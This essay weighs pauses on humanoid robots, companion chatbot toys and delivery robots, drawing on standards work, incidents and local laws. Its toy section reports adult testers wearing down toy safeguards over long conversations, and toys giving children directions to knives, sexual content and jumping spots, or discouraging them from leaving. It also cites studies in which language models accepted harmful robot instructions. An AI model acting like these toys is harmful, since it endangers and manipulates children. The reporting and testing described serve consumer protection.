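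Brooks is making a prediction more than proposing a policy. He thinks nobody will certify humanoids for zones with people in them until someone invents a much safer kind of walking robot. In a comment under the essay, someone apparently writing for Agility called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could leave its work cell, the enclosed area where it works alone. Brooks advised readers not to expect one soon. About a year later, Agility announced Digit 5, which it calls safe. That was sooner than Brooks expected, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong about certification.

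### The 2028 standard does not cover the public

People who want to wait for a standard usually mean ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers most humanoids, as well as other robots of this kind, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else.

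But ISO 25785-1 covers humanoids only in an "industrial environment", which ISO defines as a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted. Homes and places open to the public are outside its scope. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, although many humanoids still depend on remote operators for at least part of their work. If a government kept humanoids away from the public until the standard came out, it would still have no standard for judging whether they were safe in homes and public places.

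For other settings, ISO refers to a separate 2014 standard, ISO 13482. According to ISO, a new edition was in its final approval stage in June 2026. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use and considers physical contact between robots and people. China's market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The country's industry ministry wants at least 100 by 2028, some of them on ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

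Standards exist, but there seems to be no agreed test for a heavy balancing robot among untrained people. Wise said in 2025 that existing standards didn't cover the safety of humanoids. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the main safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, says humanoids are on the border between the industrial and service standards. The working group is defining its scope to avoid overlapping with ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). How safe a humanoid in a shopping centre has to be will therefore depend on how well ISO 13482 deals with falls.

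ISO 25785-1 is due around May 2028. Franklin says ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which she calls fast for a standard. She says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft and had yet to go through a wider round of comments and votes. The standard will be voluntary, but Franklin expects companies to follow it because customers and regulators will demand certification.

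The main dispute is over how detailed the requirements should be. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, a supplier in the working group, warns against being too prescriptive and says the group aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. Requiring a robot to sit down before its power goes off, for example, would be easy to check but might block a better design. An outcome rule, such as that the robot must not injure someone beside it when the power fails, would allow any design but only works if everyone uses the same test. The outcome rule is the better condition for ending a pause, provided manufacturers don't also get to choose the test.

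The makers have a large role in writing the standard. According to Tech Briefs, the leaders of the American delegation came from Boston Dynamics, Agility and Franklin's trade group, as is normal, since they know the machines best. But if a law ended a pause when the standard came out, the paused companies would help decide how soon that happened and how strict the standard was. With so many countries involved, no company can control either one alone, but regulators should still hesitate to tie a pause to the publication date.

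Workplaces already have some protection from unsafe humanoids. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Wise says humanoid makers can't expand under the kind of loose rules that driverless cars and drones had, because the law already treats humanoids as machinery. Robots performing in parks or restaurants seem to face much less scrutiny, and most of the known accidents happened in places like these.

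### What has gone wrong so far

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a G1 humanoid robot in a clown wig kicking a young boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The boy doubled over and sat down. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites Shanghai Daily, which reported that he was not seriously hurt but that his mother complained staff were slow to react. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) also reports, citing Chinese state media, that he was not seriously hurt, and adds that the park paused the show. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, relies on the Korean agency Yonhap and Chinese outlets such as Sohu. All these accounts seem to rest on one video and a few Chinese reports, and none quotes a doctor.

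Lim also reports that a G1 injured a child by swinging its arm during a dance at a festival in March, and that a robot left its track at a robot sports event and hit a spectator. Lim gives no source for either incident. NDTV describes a school sports day in Xinjiang in May where a robot tripped over itself, fell and began kicking towards the performers around it, who stepped back.

The restaurant case shows how a story gains details as it spreads. The Wall Street Journal report mentions only a humanoid "dancing uncontrollably at a restaurant". Kikar HaShabbat's *חשש גובר מהשלכות כניסת רובוטים*, an Israeli summary of that report, adds that it happened at a Haidilao restaurant in California and that the robot hit a table and sent food and dishes flying towards diners. These details must come from another source, perhaps the viral video. Neither account mentions an injury.

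The most serious workplace claim comes from Robert Gruendel, the former safety chief of the American humanoid maker Figure AI, who sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He says Figure fired him after he warned that its robots could seriously injure people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Safety Chief Claims He Was Fired After Raising Safety Concerns*. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that, according to the complaint, the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull. Figure has denied the allegations and said it dismissed him for poor performance. If the reported force is right, a humanoid can be dangerous even when it doesn't fall over.

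There appear to be no confirmed serious injuries from humanoids. Makers told the Journal they didn't know of anyone seriously hurt or killed by one, but they have an interest in saying so, and an accident inside a company might never become public.

The accidents at shows support keeping audiences further away, but they neither confirm nor weaken Brooks's warning about large robots. The only model that the reports identify in these accidents is the G1, a small robot that hurt children by carrying out its routine when they were too close. None of the reports describes a full-size humanoid falling on someone.

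### Trust, fairness and learned models

In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) think people trust humanoids before the robots have proved reliable, because a face, voice or gesture triggers the same reactions as another person would. Someone who overestimates a robot, like a boy leaning in towards one that is kicking, may stand too close or wait too long before stepping in when it malfunctions. They want designers to make a robot's limits obvious so that people trust it only as far as its performance justifies.

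They agree with Brooks that falls and loss of balance are a new type of risk that existing standards don't cover well enough. But they think making the robot itself safe is not enough, because the danger also depends on the task, the place and the people nearby. They also argue that a model trained on safe examples won't necessarily behave safely. More training data makes unsafe actions rarer but can't rule them out, so they want separate safeguards that check the model's actions as the robot runs.

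They also raise wider concerns about fairness. They argue that only wealthy institutions can afford humanoids, while poorer regions may bear the burden of mining the materials, and that replacing carers or cleaners takes away people's livelihoods and devalues care work. A safety standard would fix none of these problems, so someone who opposes humanoids for these reasons would still oppose them once a pause ended and the robots were certified safe.

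The paper is a critical essay by robotics and ethics researchers and contains no new experiments. It asks specialists in human-robot interaction to get involved early and says that responsibility lies with the people who build and use humanoids, but it doesn't call for a pause.

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Andrew Hundt and colleagues recommended that developers pause, rework or even wind down robotics methods that act out stereotypes or cause other harm, until they can prove the results safe, effective and just. The researchers tested a published method for controlling a robot arm with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They gave the robot blocks with photographs of people's faces and commands such as packing "the criminal block" into a box. A photograph can't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have picked up nothing. Instead, its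 choices followed stereotypes about race and gender.

They asked for a pause on methods, so it could apply to a factory arm as well as a humanoid. The condition for ending the pause is hard to meet because there is no agreed test for "just."

Their 2025 follow-up, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models that could control robots. The researchers described robot tasks involving people of different races, genders, religions, nationalities and disabilities, and compared the models' answers. Some models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. The researchers also gave the models open-ended instructions, some dangerous or illegal. The models accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away a disabled person's mobility aid.

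The results are worrying but limited. The researchers studied the models' written answers, and no robot carried out the instructions. Companies have since replaced many of the models, and a robot may have other safeguards. Still, a robot could pass every fall test and then take someone's walking frame because a user told it to. A standard about balance wouldn't cover that. Franklin says ISO has set up another working group on datasets for humanoids, which may deal with part of the problem. An audit like the one in the 2025 study is cheap enough that makers could repeat it whenever they update a model.

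### Do the objections defeat the argument?

One objection is that better designs avoid the problem. Yuzhe Qin, a founder of Dexmate, told the Journal that his company puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base and that the robot "will not fall". Lighter robots help too. An adult-height humanoid weighing 30 kg, about what the manufacturer 1X says its household robot weighs, would release around 235 joules in a fall, a third as much as the 91 kg robot.

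This objection works against a pause on all "humanoids" but not against one on heavy walking robots. It supports defining the pause by what happens when a robot loses power, which would also encourage makers to build safer machines. A robot with a stable base can still hurt people, though, because its arms can hit them.

Others point out that humanoids can work behind fences. Agility's robots already work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, which is compatible with keeping humanoids away from people. A show could keep its audience 3 metres back, which would probably have prevented the kick in Xinjiang without any pause. That wouldn't work in a home, because a circle with a 3-metre radius covers 28 square metres, more than many living rooms, and a household robot that has to stay that far from everyone isn't much use.

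The lack of confirmed serious injuries is only weak evidence that humanoids are not very dangerous. Suppose 20,000 humanoids had each spent a year among people without seriously injuring anyone. The "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that haven't happened yet, would still allow a true rate of up to 3 in 20,000 a year with 95% confidence. At that rate, the billion humanoids that the Journal says Morgan Stanley projects by 2050 would seriously injure 150,000 people a year. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, but a clean record can't rule it out. The real evidence is thinner than in the example, because many of today's humanoids are small or work away from the public.

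Industrial robots also went years without a known death. They started work in American factories in 1961, and the first known death came on 25 January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with that accident. The American safety standard for industrial robots followed in 1986.

The most difficult objection to keeping humanoids away from people is that a good standard needs data from real use. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, before standards are ready. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who says robots have to learn from every unexpected failure and that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting that data. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has a reason to stress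 this, but he is probably right that a factory can't reproduce a home with children, pets and clutter.

However, engineers can learn how a robot falls without involving the public. They can cut its power in a laboratory thousands of times, and employees can test it in mock homes. But they can't fully learn from these tests how untrained people will behave around it. This gap would justify small supervised trials in real homes with adults who agreed to take part, but not selling heavy walking robots to households to find out.

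The argument therefore supports a narrower pause than its usual wording suggests, covering only heavy walking robots in homes and crowds. The pause should end for each robot model when it passes a named test, whether or not ISO has published a standard. An independent laboratory could cut the robot's power in mid-step beside an adult-sized crash-test dummy, then a toddler-sized one, and measure the forces on each. It could repeat the test with the robot carrying a load, since Digit 5 can lift up to 50 pounds. A regulator would still have to set the force limits and check the learned model separately. But makers with safe designs could pass before 2028, while the rest would have to keep their robots behind a fence until they passed.

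## Should chatbot toys be paused to protect children?

The argument for pausing chatbot toys is about what they tell children and how children come to feel about them, rather than the danger of a robot falling on someone. California's legislature accepted that argument in 2026, and on 10 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867, a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, presents it as the first such moratorium in the United States.

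### What California's law stops

According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), nobody may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keep one to sell, or offer one to a retailer. The prohibition takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026) and expires on 1 January 2031.

The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The chatbot definition excludes bots for customer service and other business uses, and video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or give replies likely to stir the user's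 emotions. The law therefore bans a plush panda that chats and remembers, but not an ordinary smart speaker beside a child's bed.

Almost no legislators voted against the bill. The Senate passed it 39–0 when it still covered toys for anyone under 18, according to *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The Assembly then voted 74–1 for a version that lowered the age to 16, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0. The lower age probably makes little difference, because makers aim most of these toys at much younger children. The final text also changes "product" to "physical product", which makes it clearer that an app is not a toy.

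The bill leaves enforcement to private lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) explains that a person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a forbidden toy, but the final text has no such exception.

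A covered toy would remain prohibited even if its maker added content filters, parental controls or session limits, according to the National Law Review. Testing or certification would not make it legal either. The maker would have to change the toy so that it no longer counted as a companion chatbot.

### What testers got the toys to say

Much of the evidence behind the law comes from the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that publishes a toy safety report every November. In 2025 its researchers tested four toys for children aged 3 to 12. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, these were a teddy bear called Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok, and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, raised adult subjects, and said they had to leave.

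Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. It ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models. According to the Assembly committee, Kumma reliably told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It explained how to light a match, while warning that matches are for grown-ups. When a researcher mentioned sexual fetishes, it described several and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Some of the explicit conversations lasted more than ten minutes, according to Combs (2025). Two of the four toys also at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to PIRG's report, excerpted in FlowingData (2025).

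In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, and two failed badly. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, both marketed for children as young as three, held sexually explicit conversations. R.J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's report, says in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that both toys at first responded as if to a child but stopped doing so as the conversation went on. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the panda's after 30 to 40.

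The way chatbots work suggests why. A toy maker typically gives the model hidden instructions, such as "you are talking to a small child", and the model reads them along with the conversation so far before each reply. The instructions make up much of that text after a minute but only a small part after half an hour, when the recent conversation may influence the reply more. Some chatbots also drop the oldest text when a conversation gets too long. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on didn't clear its memory. Cross warned that it might carry over what an adult or older sibling had said into a younger child's conversation.

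These tests show what the toys can do, which may be very different from what they usually do. The testers were adults trying to get past the safeguards, and Cross says this took extended questioning. Some of the answers are also less alarming than they sound. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* reports that, according to the Maryland branch of PIRG, all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous household items. But the items included batteries, and most children already know where knives are kept. None of these reports describes a child who was hurt after following a toy's advice.

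But testers didn't always have to persist to get a bad answer. *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from the senator's office, reproduces a short exchange in which a tester told the Miko robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. A five-year-old could easily have that conversation. KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids* reports that in tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, more than a quarter of the toys' answers included inappropriate content such as self-harm, drugs or risky behaviour. That share depends on which questions the testers chose, so it doesn't show how often a typical child would hear such answers.

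The slow failure of the safeguards is the most important finding because it defeats the usual protection of having a parent try the toy first. A parent who talks to the panda for ten minutes will probably find it well behaved, but may be in another room by the time its safeguards weaken.

PIRG's results also suggest a gap in California's definition. Cross says the panda was the only one of the seven toys with longer-term memory. The maker of a toy that forgets each conversation could argue that the toy isn't a companion chatbot because it can't sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If a court agreed, the law would cover the panda but not the bunny, which failed PIRG's tests for the second year in a row, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026).

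### Can a child become too attached to a toy?

Better filters could stop a toy from talking about sex or matches, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent emotional dependence, where a child relies on a machine so heavily for comfort or company that they struggle without it or turn to it instead of to people.

In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics argued that children learn social skills from people and imaginative play, whereas companion chatbots are designed to simulate attachment. Gounardes's office adds that children under five can't tell AI from a human, and that some toys come with subscriptions, virtual currencies and paywalled content. A company that charges by the month earns more from a child who can't stop using the toy, so it has a reason to encourage dependence.

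Sameer Hinduja, who researches how young people use technology, thinks the fear that children will become attached to AI toys is misplaced. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026), he points out that children have always loved stuffed animals, told them secrets and been heartbroken to lose them, and that developmental researchers consider this healthy. He says AI toys are new in that they talk back, and that rules can govern what they say and how they respond.

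He is right that attachment to a toy isn't harmful in itself. But an ordinary teddy bear does nothing when a child puts it down, while two of the toys that PIRG tested in 2025 at times tried to keep the user playing. A rule could forbid that, which would be consistent with Hinduja's argument. A rule would be much harder to write for a toy that is polite, safe and always available, because nobody knows whether a year with such a toy would leave a child with fewer friends.

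There is very little research on young children and chatbot toys. Hinduja describes a University of Cambridge study in which researchers watched 14 young children play with a leading AI toy. When one three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it misunderstood, answered that it was a happy little bot, and tried to change the subject. This shows that a toy can miss a child's distress, but the study was small and covered only short periods of play, so it can't show whether children become dependent. There seems to be no controlled experiment that follows young children with chatbot toys and similar children without them.

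The stronger evidence concerns older users and apps. In his statement to the committee, Padilla cited the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed a close relationship with a chatbot and, according to a lawsuit, had grown more isolated over the preceding months. The committee also cites a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which the few who used it as a companion were lonelier and socialised less. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so the survey can't show which came first. Cases like Setzer's are a reason to take dependence seriously, but they involve teenagers using apps that SB 867 doesn't cover, and it's unclear how much they reveal about a four-year-old with a chatbot toy.

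### Who has to use the four years?

Supporters of the moratorium argue that young children can't judge the risks and parents can't easily detect them. Padilla says the pause also gives safety regulations time to catch up. In early 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for toy safety, still had no formal guidance on AI toys, according to Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?*. Children also seem likely to lose little by waiting. Toy makers say their products offer personalised learning, but nobody seems to have shown that a chatbot toy teaches a three-year-old more than a parent with a picture book does.

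However, SB 867 doesn't require anyone to use the time to conduct a study or write a safety standard, and it provides no money. Its supporters are relying on future lawmakers to do the work voluntarily. If nobody does, the prohibition will lapse in 2031 and the panda could go back on sale unchanged. A company that fixed its toy in 2027 would have to wait as long as one that had done nothing.

New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the first draft of New York's moratorium, would have required the state's attorney general, mental health commissioner and two other officials to publish a report within four years. The report would have examined, among other things, whether chatbot toys create emotional dependency or replace human contact, how toys respond to a child in danger, and whether parents use the controls. The amended version that the Senate passed doesn't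 require a study. On 2 June 2026, the day of the announcement, Gounardes's office still said that the moratorium would run while a task force studied the risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and lasts five years, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026). It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026). The attorney general can act against a toy without proving that it has hurt anyone.

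### Hinduja's case against a sales ban

Hinduja's main objection is that a sales ban would keep researchers from gathering evidence, so he thinks California will know about as much about AI toys in 2031 as it does now. He says an afternoon in a laboratory can't show how a year of ordinary use affects a developing child, so researchers need to study the toys while they are in homes.

He is only partly right. Californians will still be able to own the toys, so researchers can study the ones already in homes. They can also study children in states where sales continue, and could compare them with children in California and New York. Hinduja himself says researchers have very little data so far, even though shops were free to sell the toys.

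But the laws do make some research harder. New York's text forbids distributing chatbot toys and has no exception for science, so a university that lent them to families might be breaking the law. Companies also have less reason to pay for studies of a product they can't sell. Comparing states would also become harder if more of them adopted bans, which the advocacy group Public Citizen wants, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. A moratorium with a required study, like New York's first draft, would answer most of this objection.

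Hinduja also argues that the ban treats careful and careless companies alike. A toy that shows parents every transcript, deletes recordings after 90 days and has working controls is as illegal as one with none of these features, so California gives companies no reason to invest in safety. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to make toys safer. A large state-funded study would address the worry about research but not this flaw, because when a toy could return to the market still wouldn't depend on how safe it was.

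He adds that children kept away from a talking bear can still reach chatbots on a phone or tablet. In a national survey that he published with Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. That weakens the case for including toys for 14- and 15-year-olds, but it matters less for three-year-olds, who rarely install apps themselves. California also regulates chatbots on phones. An earlier state law requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take a break, but only every three hours, and both the panda and the bunny lost their safeguards much sooner than that.

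### What happened when testers went public

Another argument against a moratorium is that public testing already works, and the main example is FoloToy's bear, Kumma. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies after PIRG published its findings in November 2025. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and carried out a safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reports that PIRG retested Kumma when it went back on sale and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed fetishes. Hinduja notes that this took only weeks and didn't require a ban.

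Other companies have responded. Cross says that Miko is no longer clingy when a user leaves, and parents can turn off its chatbot while keeping its games and stories. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for the toys that PIRG flagged in 2026. Amazon has since announced that it must approve AI toys before anyone sells them on its site, according to Common Dreams.

The Toy Association, the industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums, favours studying the toys' safety and has written guidelines for makers of AI toys, according to ConsumerAffairs. Its members would lose sales under a ban, but Kumma and Miko are evidence that makers can improve their toys quickly.

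Public testing finds problems only in the toys that somebody tests. PIRG tested four toys for its 2025 report and seven for the next one, and children may have been using them for months before the results came out. Bad publicity doesn't always work either, as the bunny shows. And FoloToy did pause sales of Kumma, then checked and changed the toy before selling it again. The episode is therefore good evidence against pausing every toy until a fixed date, but it also supports pausing an individual toy until it passes a test.

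### Limits on dependence without a sales ban

In December 2026, China's industry ministry sought comments on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence, limit emotional companionship and let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they were switched on, and each would carry a tamper-proof identifier. The proposal also covers privacy, including consent to data collection and the erasure of all data when a robot is scrapped.

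| | California | New York | China's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Companion chatbot toys for under-16s | Companion chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under | Humanoid robots |
| Stops | Manufacture and sale | Manufacture, distribution and sale | Neither |
| Dates | January 2027 to January 2031 | February 2027 to February 2032 | None set |
| What lets a maker sell | Removing the companion features | Removing the companion features | Meeting the standard |
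| Study required | No | No, after an amendment | None reported |

The Chinese approach keeps useful robots on sale and gives careful makers an advantage. But the ministry has only proposed to develop the standard, so nobody can yet tell how an inspector would measure "encouraging dependence". The standard presumably wouldn't cover a talking bear, because it isn't a humanoid. The protections also suit adults better than small children. A label or spoken reminder that something is a robot doesn't help a child who doesn't understand what that means. A four-year-old who loves a toy is also unlikely to switch off its affectionate behaviour, though a parent who knew there was a problem could.

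New York lawmakers have considered a similar restriction on chatbots in general. A bill described by Senator Kristen Gonzalez's office would prohibit companies from offering minors chatbots with certain unsafe features, including many that stimulate emotional connections. Unlike either state's toy moratorium, it would cover the phone apps that worry Hinduja.

The evidence supports a pause on chatbot toys for young children, but not the one California enacted. A better law would let each toy return to sale as soon as it passed a test by an independent laboratory. Testers would talk to the toy for several hours, asking questions a child might ask as well as the kind PIRG asked. They would say goodbye to see whether it tried to stop them leaving, and check the next day what it remembered. The laboratory would have to repeat the test whenever the maker changed the model. This test would have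 caught every failure described here and let the repaired Kumma back into shops within weeks.

It wouldn't detect emotional dependence, which may take months to develop. To look for that, the state could fund a trial with volunteer families and exempt it from the ban. Miko's new switch would make the trial fairly simple, since half the children could have the robot with its chatbot on and half with it off. Researchers could compare how much time the two groups spent with friends and family, and how they reacted when the robot was taken away. Padilla has objected to using children as experimental subjects. But unlike parents who buy an untested toy in a shop, parents in the trial would know what they had agreed to, and researchers could stop it if children seemed to be suffering.

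## May a city halt delivery robots that residents never agreed to?

Parents choose to buy a talking bear, but most people who meet a delivery robot on the pavement never asked for it; only the customer waiting for the food did. Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, argued about this for much of 2026. Council member Ardy Kassakhian complained that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks for this business enterprise", according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

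His complaint rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A pavement belongs to the public, and most people can't avoid using it.
2. A company that runs robots there takes up some of the space and changes what walking there is like.
3. A company that wants to use public space this way should get the public's permission first.
4. This company didn't.

If all four are true, the company should stop until the public has decided. The argument applies even if the robots are safe, because a cart that never touched anyone would still be using space that nobody had offered its owner. Residents could also knowingly accept robots that sometimes bump into people. Ara Najarian, another Glendale council member, said the carts were "not causing accidents" in CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*, but that answers a complaint about safety, not consent. A pause based on consent ends with a vote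 rather than a safety test, so it's easy to tell when it is over.

### What happened in Glendale

Most of the robots in the dispute belong to Serve Robotics, a California company that says it always talks to officials before entering a city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). The company acknowledged to CBS News that Glendale's leaders had not expected the robots. Council members say they didn't know at first which company ran them.

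On 31 March the council voted 3–2 to have staff prepare a moratorium for a later meeting while they studied other cities' rules. Butcher reports both sides' reasons in the Crescenta Valley Weekly. Kassakhian said the robots "just showed up on our streets", and Vartan Gharpetian, who also voted yes, said no one knew anything about them. Najarian, then the mayor, voted no because he thought the robots behaved better than delivery drivers who double-park and run across traffic. Dan Brotman said the robots could take cars off the road.

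Glendale had not imposed the moratorium, as ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots* made clear, and the robots kept running. The Los Angeles Times and Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* both wrongly reported that the city had imposed it.

Over the next three and a half months, staff met the two companies operating in the city, compared the rules in Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood, and surveyed 38 local businesses. According to Butcher, the 13 restaurants that used the robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10, while several shops that didn't use them worried about crowded pavements and pedestrian safety. The survey is useful, but it didn't include pedestrians, whose consent is at issue.

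In July the council dropped the moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot programme. Kassakhian, by then the mayor, and Gharpetian voted no. Elen Asatryan said she was "not for a moratorium". Brotman's comments suggest that he opposed the March motion. If he did, Asatryan must have cast the third vote for it, and her change of mind helped to end the moratorium.

In September the council approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, again over the objections of Kassakhian and Gharpetian. According to Butcher, each company must first sign an agreement with the city, which can cancel it on 30 days' notice without having to show that the company did anything wrong.

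Serve supplied most of the numbers in this debate. In May it claimed more than 17,000 deliveries in Glendale, and by July it claimed 20,000 since January 2025, or about 36 a day, for 182 businesses. Its representative told the council that this meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that every delivery replaced one. Some customers would surely have walked, since Serve's trips are typically under 1.5 miles, and others would have cooked.

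Serve also says that over 99% of its deliveries are completed without problems. Its founder, Ali Kashani, puts the success rate at 99.8% in Global News' *Delivery robots could be coming back to Vancouver’s streets* (2026). At those rates, between 40 and 200 of the 20,000 deliveries went wrong. But a company presumably counts a delivery as successful when the food arrives, even if somebody had to step into the road to let the robot pass.

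### Chicago, Vancouver and Portland

In Chicago, Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let delivery robots expand further into the 1st Ward, which he represents. He first held a public meeting with Serve and its competitor Coco, then circulated an online survey. About 500 people answered, and nearly 83% strongly disagreed with the expansion, according to Futurism. La Spata let Coco keep the area it already served.

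The refusal didn't stop the robots elsewhere in the city. In early December, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that Serve had moved into three more neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents. John Roberts, a Chicagoan, began to object after his family had to dodge a robot on a walk. He wants all the city's robots suspended until there are safety tests and clear rules. His petition had about 4,400 signatures when MyJoyOnline reported on it, but the city has not met its demands.

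Vancouver's council voted on delivery robots before they were due to start, which meets the condition in the consent argument. In May 2026 it approved a six-month pilot in which Serve would deliver food downtown and in the Kitsilano area, according to Daily Hive. Then an election changed the council. In November, Councillor Lucy Maloney proposed ending the pilot because of the robots' "privatization of public spaces", the barriers they create for disabled people, and their effect on local jobs. Her motion, *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026), refers to "pausing and reviewing" the previous council's decisions. But it directs staff to rescind the pilot and gives no condition for resuming it, so it would cancel the pilot rather than pause it.

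The motion passed with only one councillor, Mike Klassen, opposed, according to Pravda.ru's *Vancouver City Council authorizes audit into 2026 budget cuts*. Pravda.ru is a Russian site, but its account seems to follow local reporting by Hyslop (2026) in *Vancouver Council Passes ‘the People’s Audit’*. Klassen, who had proposed the pilot, said that cancelling it sent a bad signal to technology companies.

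Portland, Oregon, is considering a moratorium on building bases for delivery drones, which fly over people's homes instead of using the pavement. Amazon applied in September to build one at its warehouse in the north of the city, and neighbours objected to the noise and the loss of privacy. Amazon cancelled its first permit meeting on 13 October. The next day eleven councillors voted to consider the moratorium, with one absent, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026).

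State law requires the city to wait at least 45 days before voting on the moratorium itself, so the council could not vote before 28 November. It seems not to have voted by early December. Councillor Elana Pirtle-Guiney said the moratorium would last only until the city had written rules for drone bases. If the council adopts it, Portland's pause will start before the delivery service does.

### How much agreement is enough?

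The Chicago survey is weak evidence of what the ward wants. About 1% of the ward's roughly 55,000 residents answered. If La Spata's office had picked 500 residents at random, the 83% result would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points. But people choose whether to fill in an online survey, and those annoyed by the robots are more likely to do so. Kashani says that most people in Los Angeles are "completely indifferent" to the robots. He has an interest in saying so, but he and La Spata could both be right, because indifferent people tend not to answer surveys.

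Elections are better evidence of consent, but they are rarely about robots. Maloney's motion claims a "clear mandate" from Vancouver's voters, yet it also covers building rules, a bike lane and speed limits. Few people can have chosen a council because of delivery carts. Still, elected councils made both of Vancouver's decisions, so anyone who argues from consent and accepts the November vote also has to accept the May one.

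It's also unclear which group of people has to agree. Kashani says more than 20 American states have passed laws that broadly permit pavement robots. Elected legislatures in those states have already agreed, although many of their voters may never meet a robot. A ward better represents the people who do. But a company that one ward refuses can move to the next, so the robots may end up where residents are least organised rather than where residents most want them.

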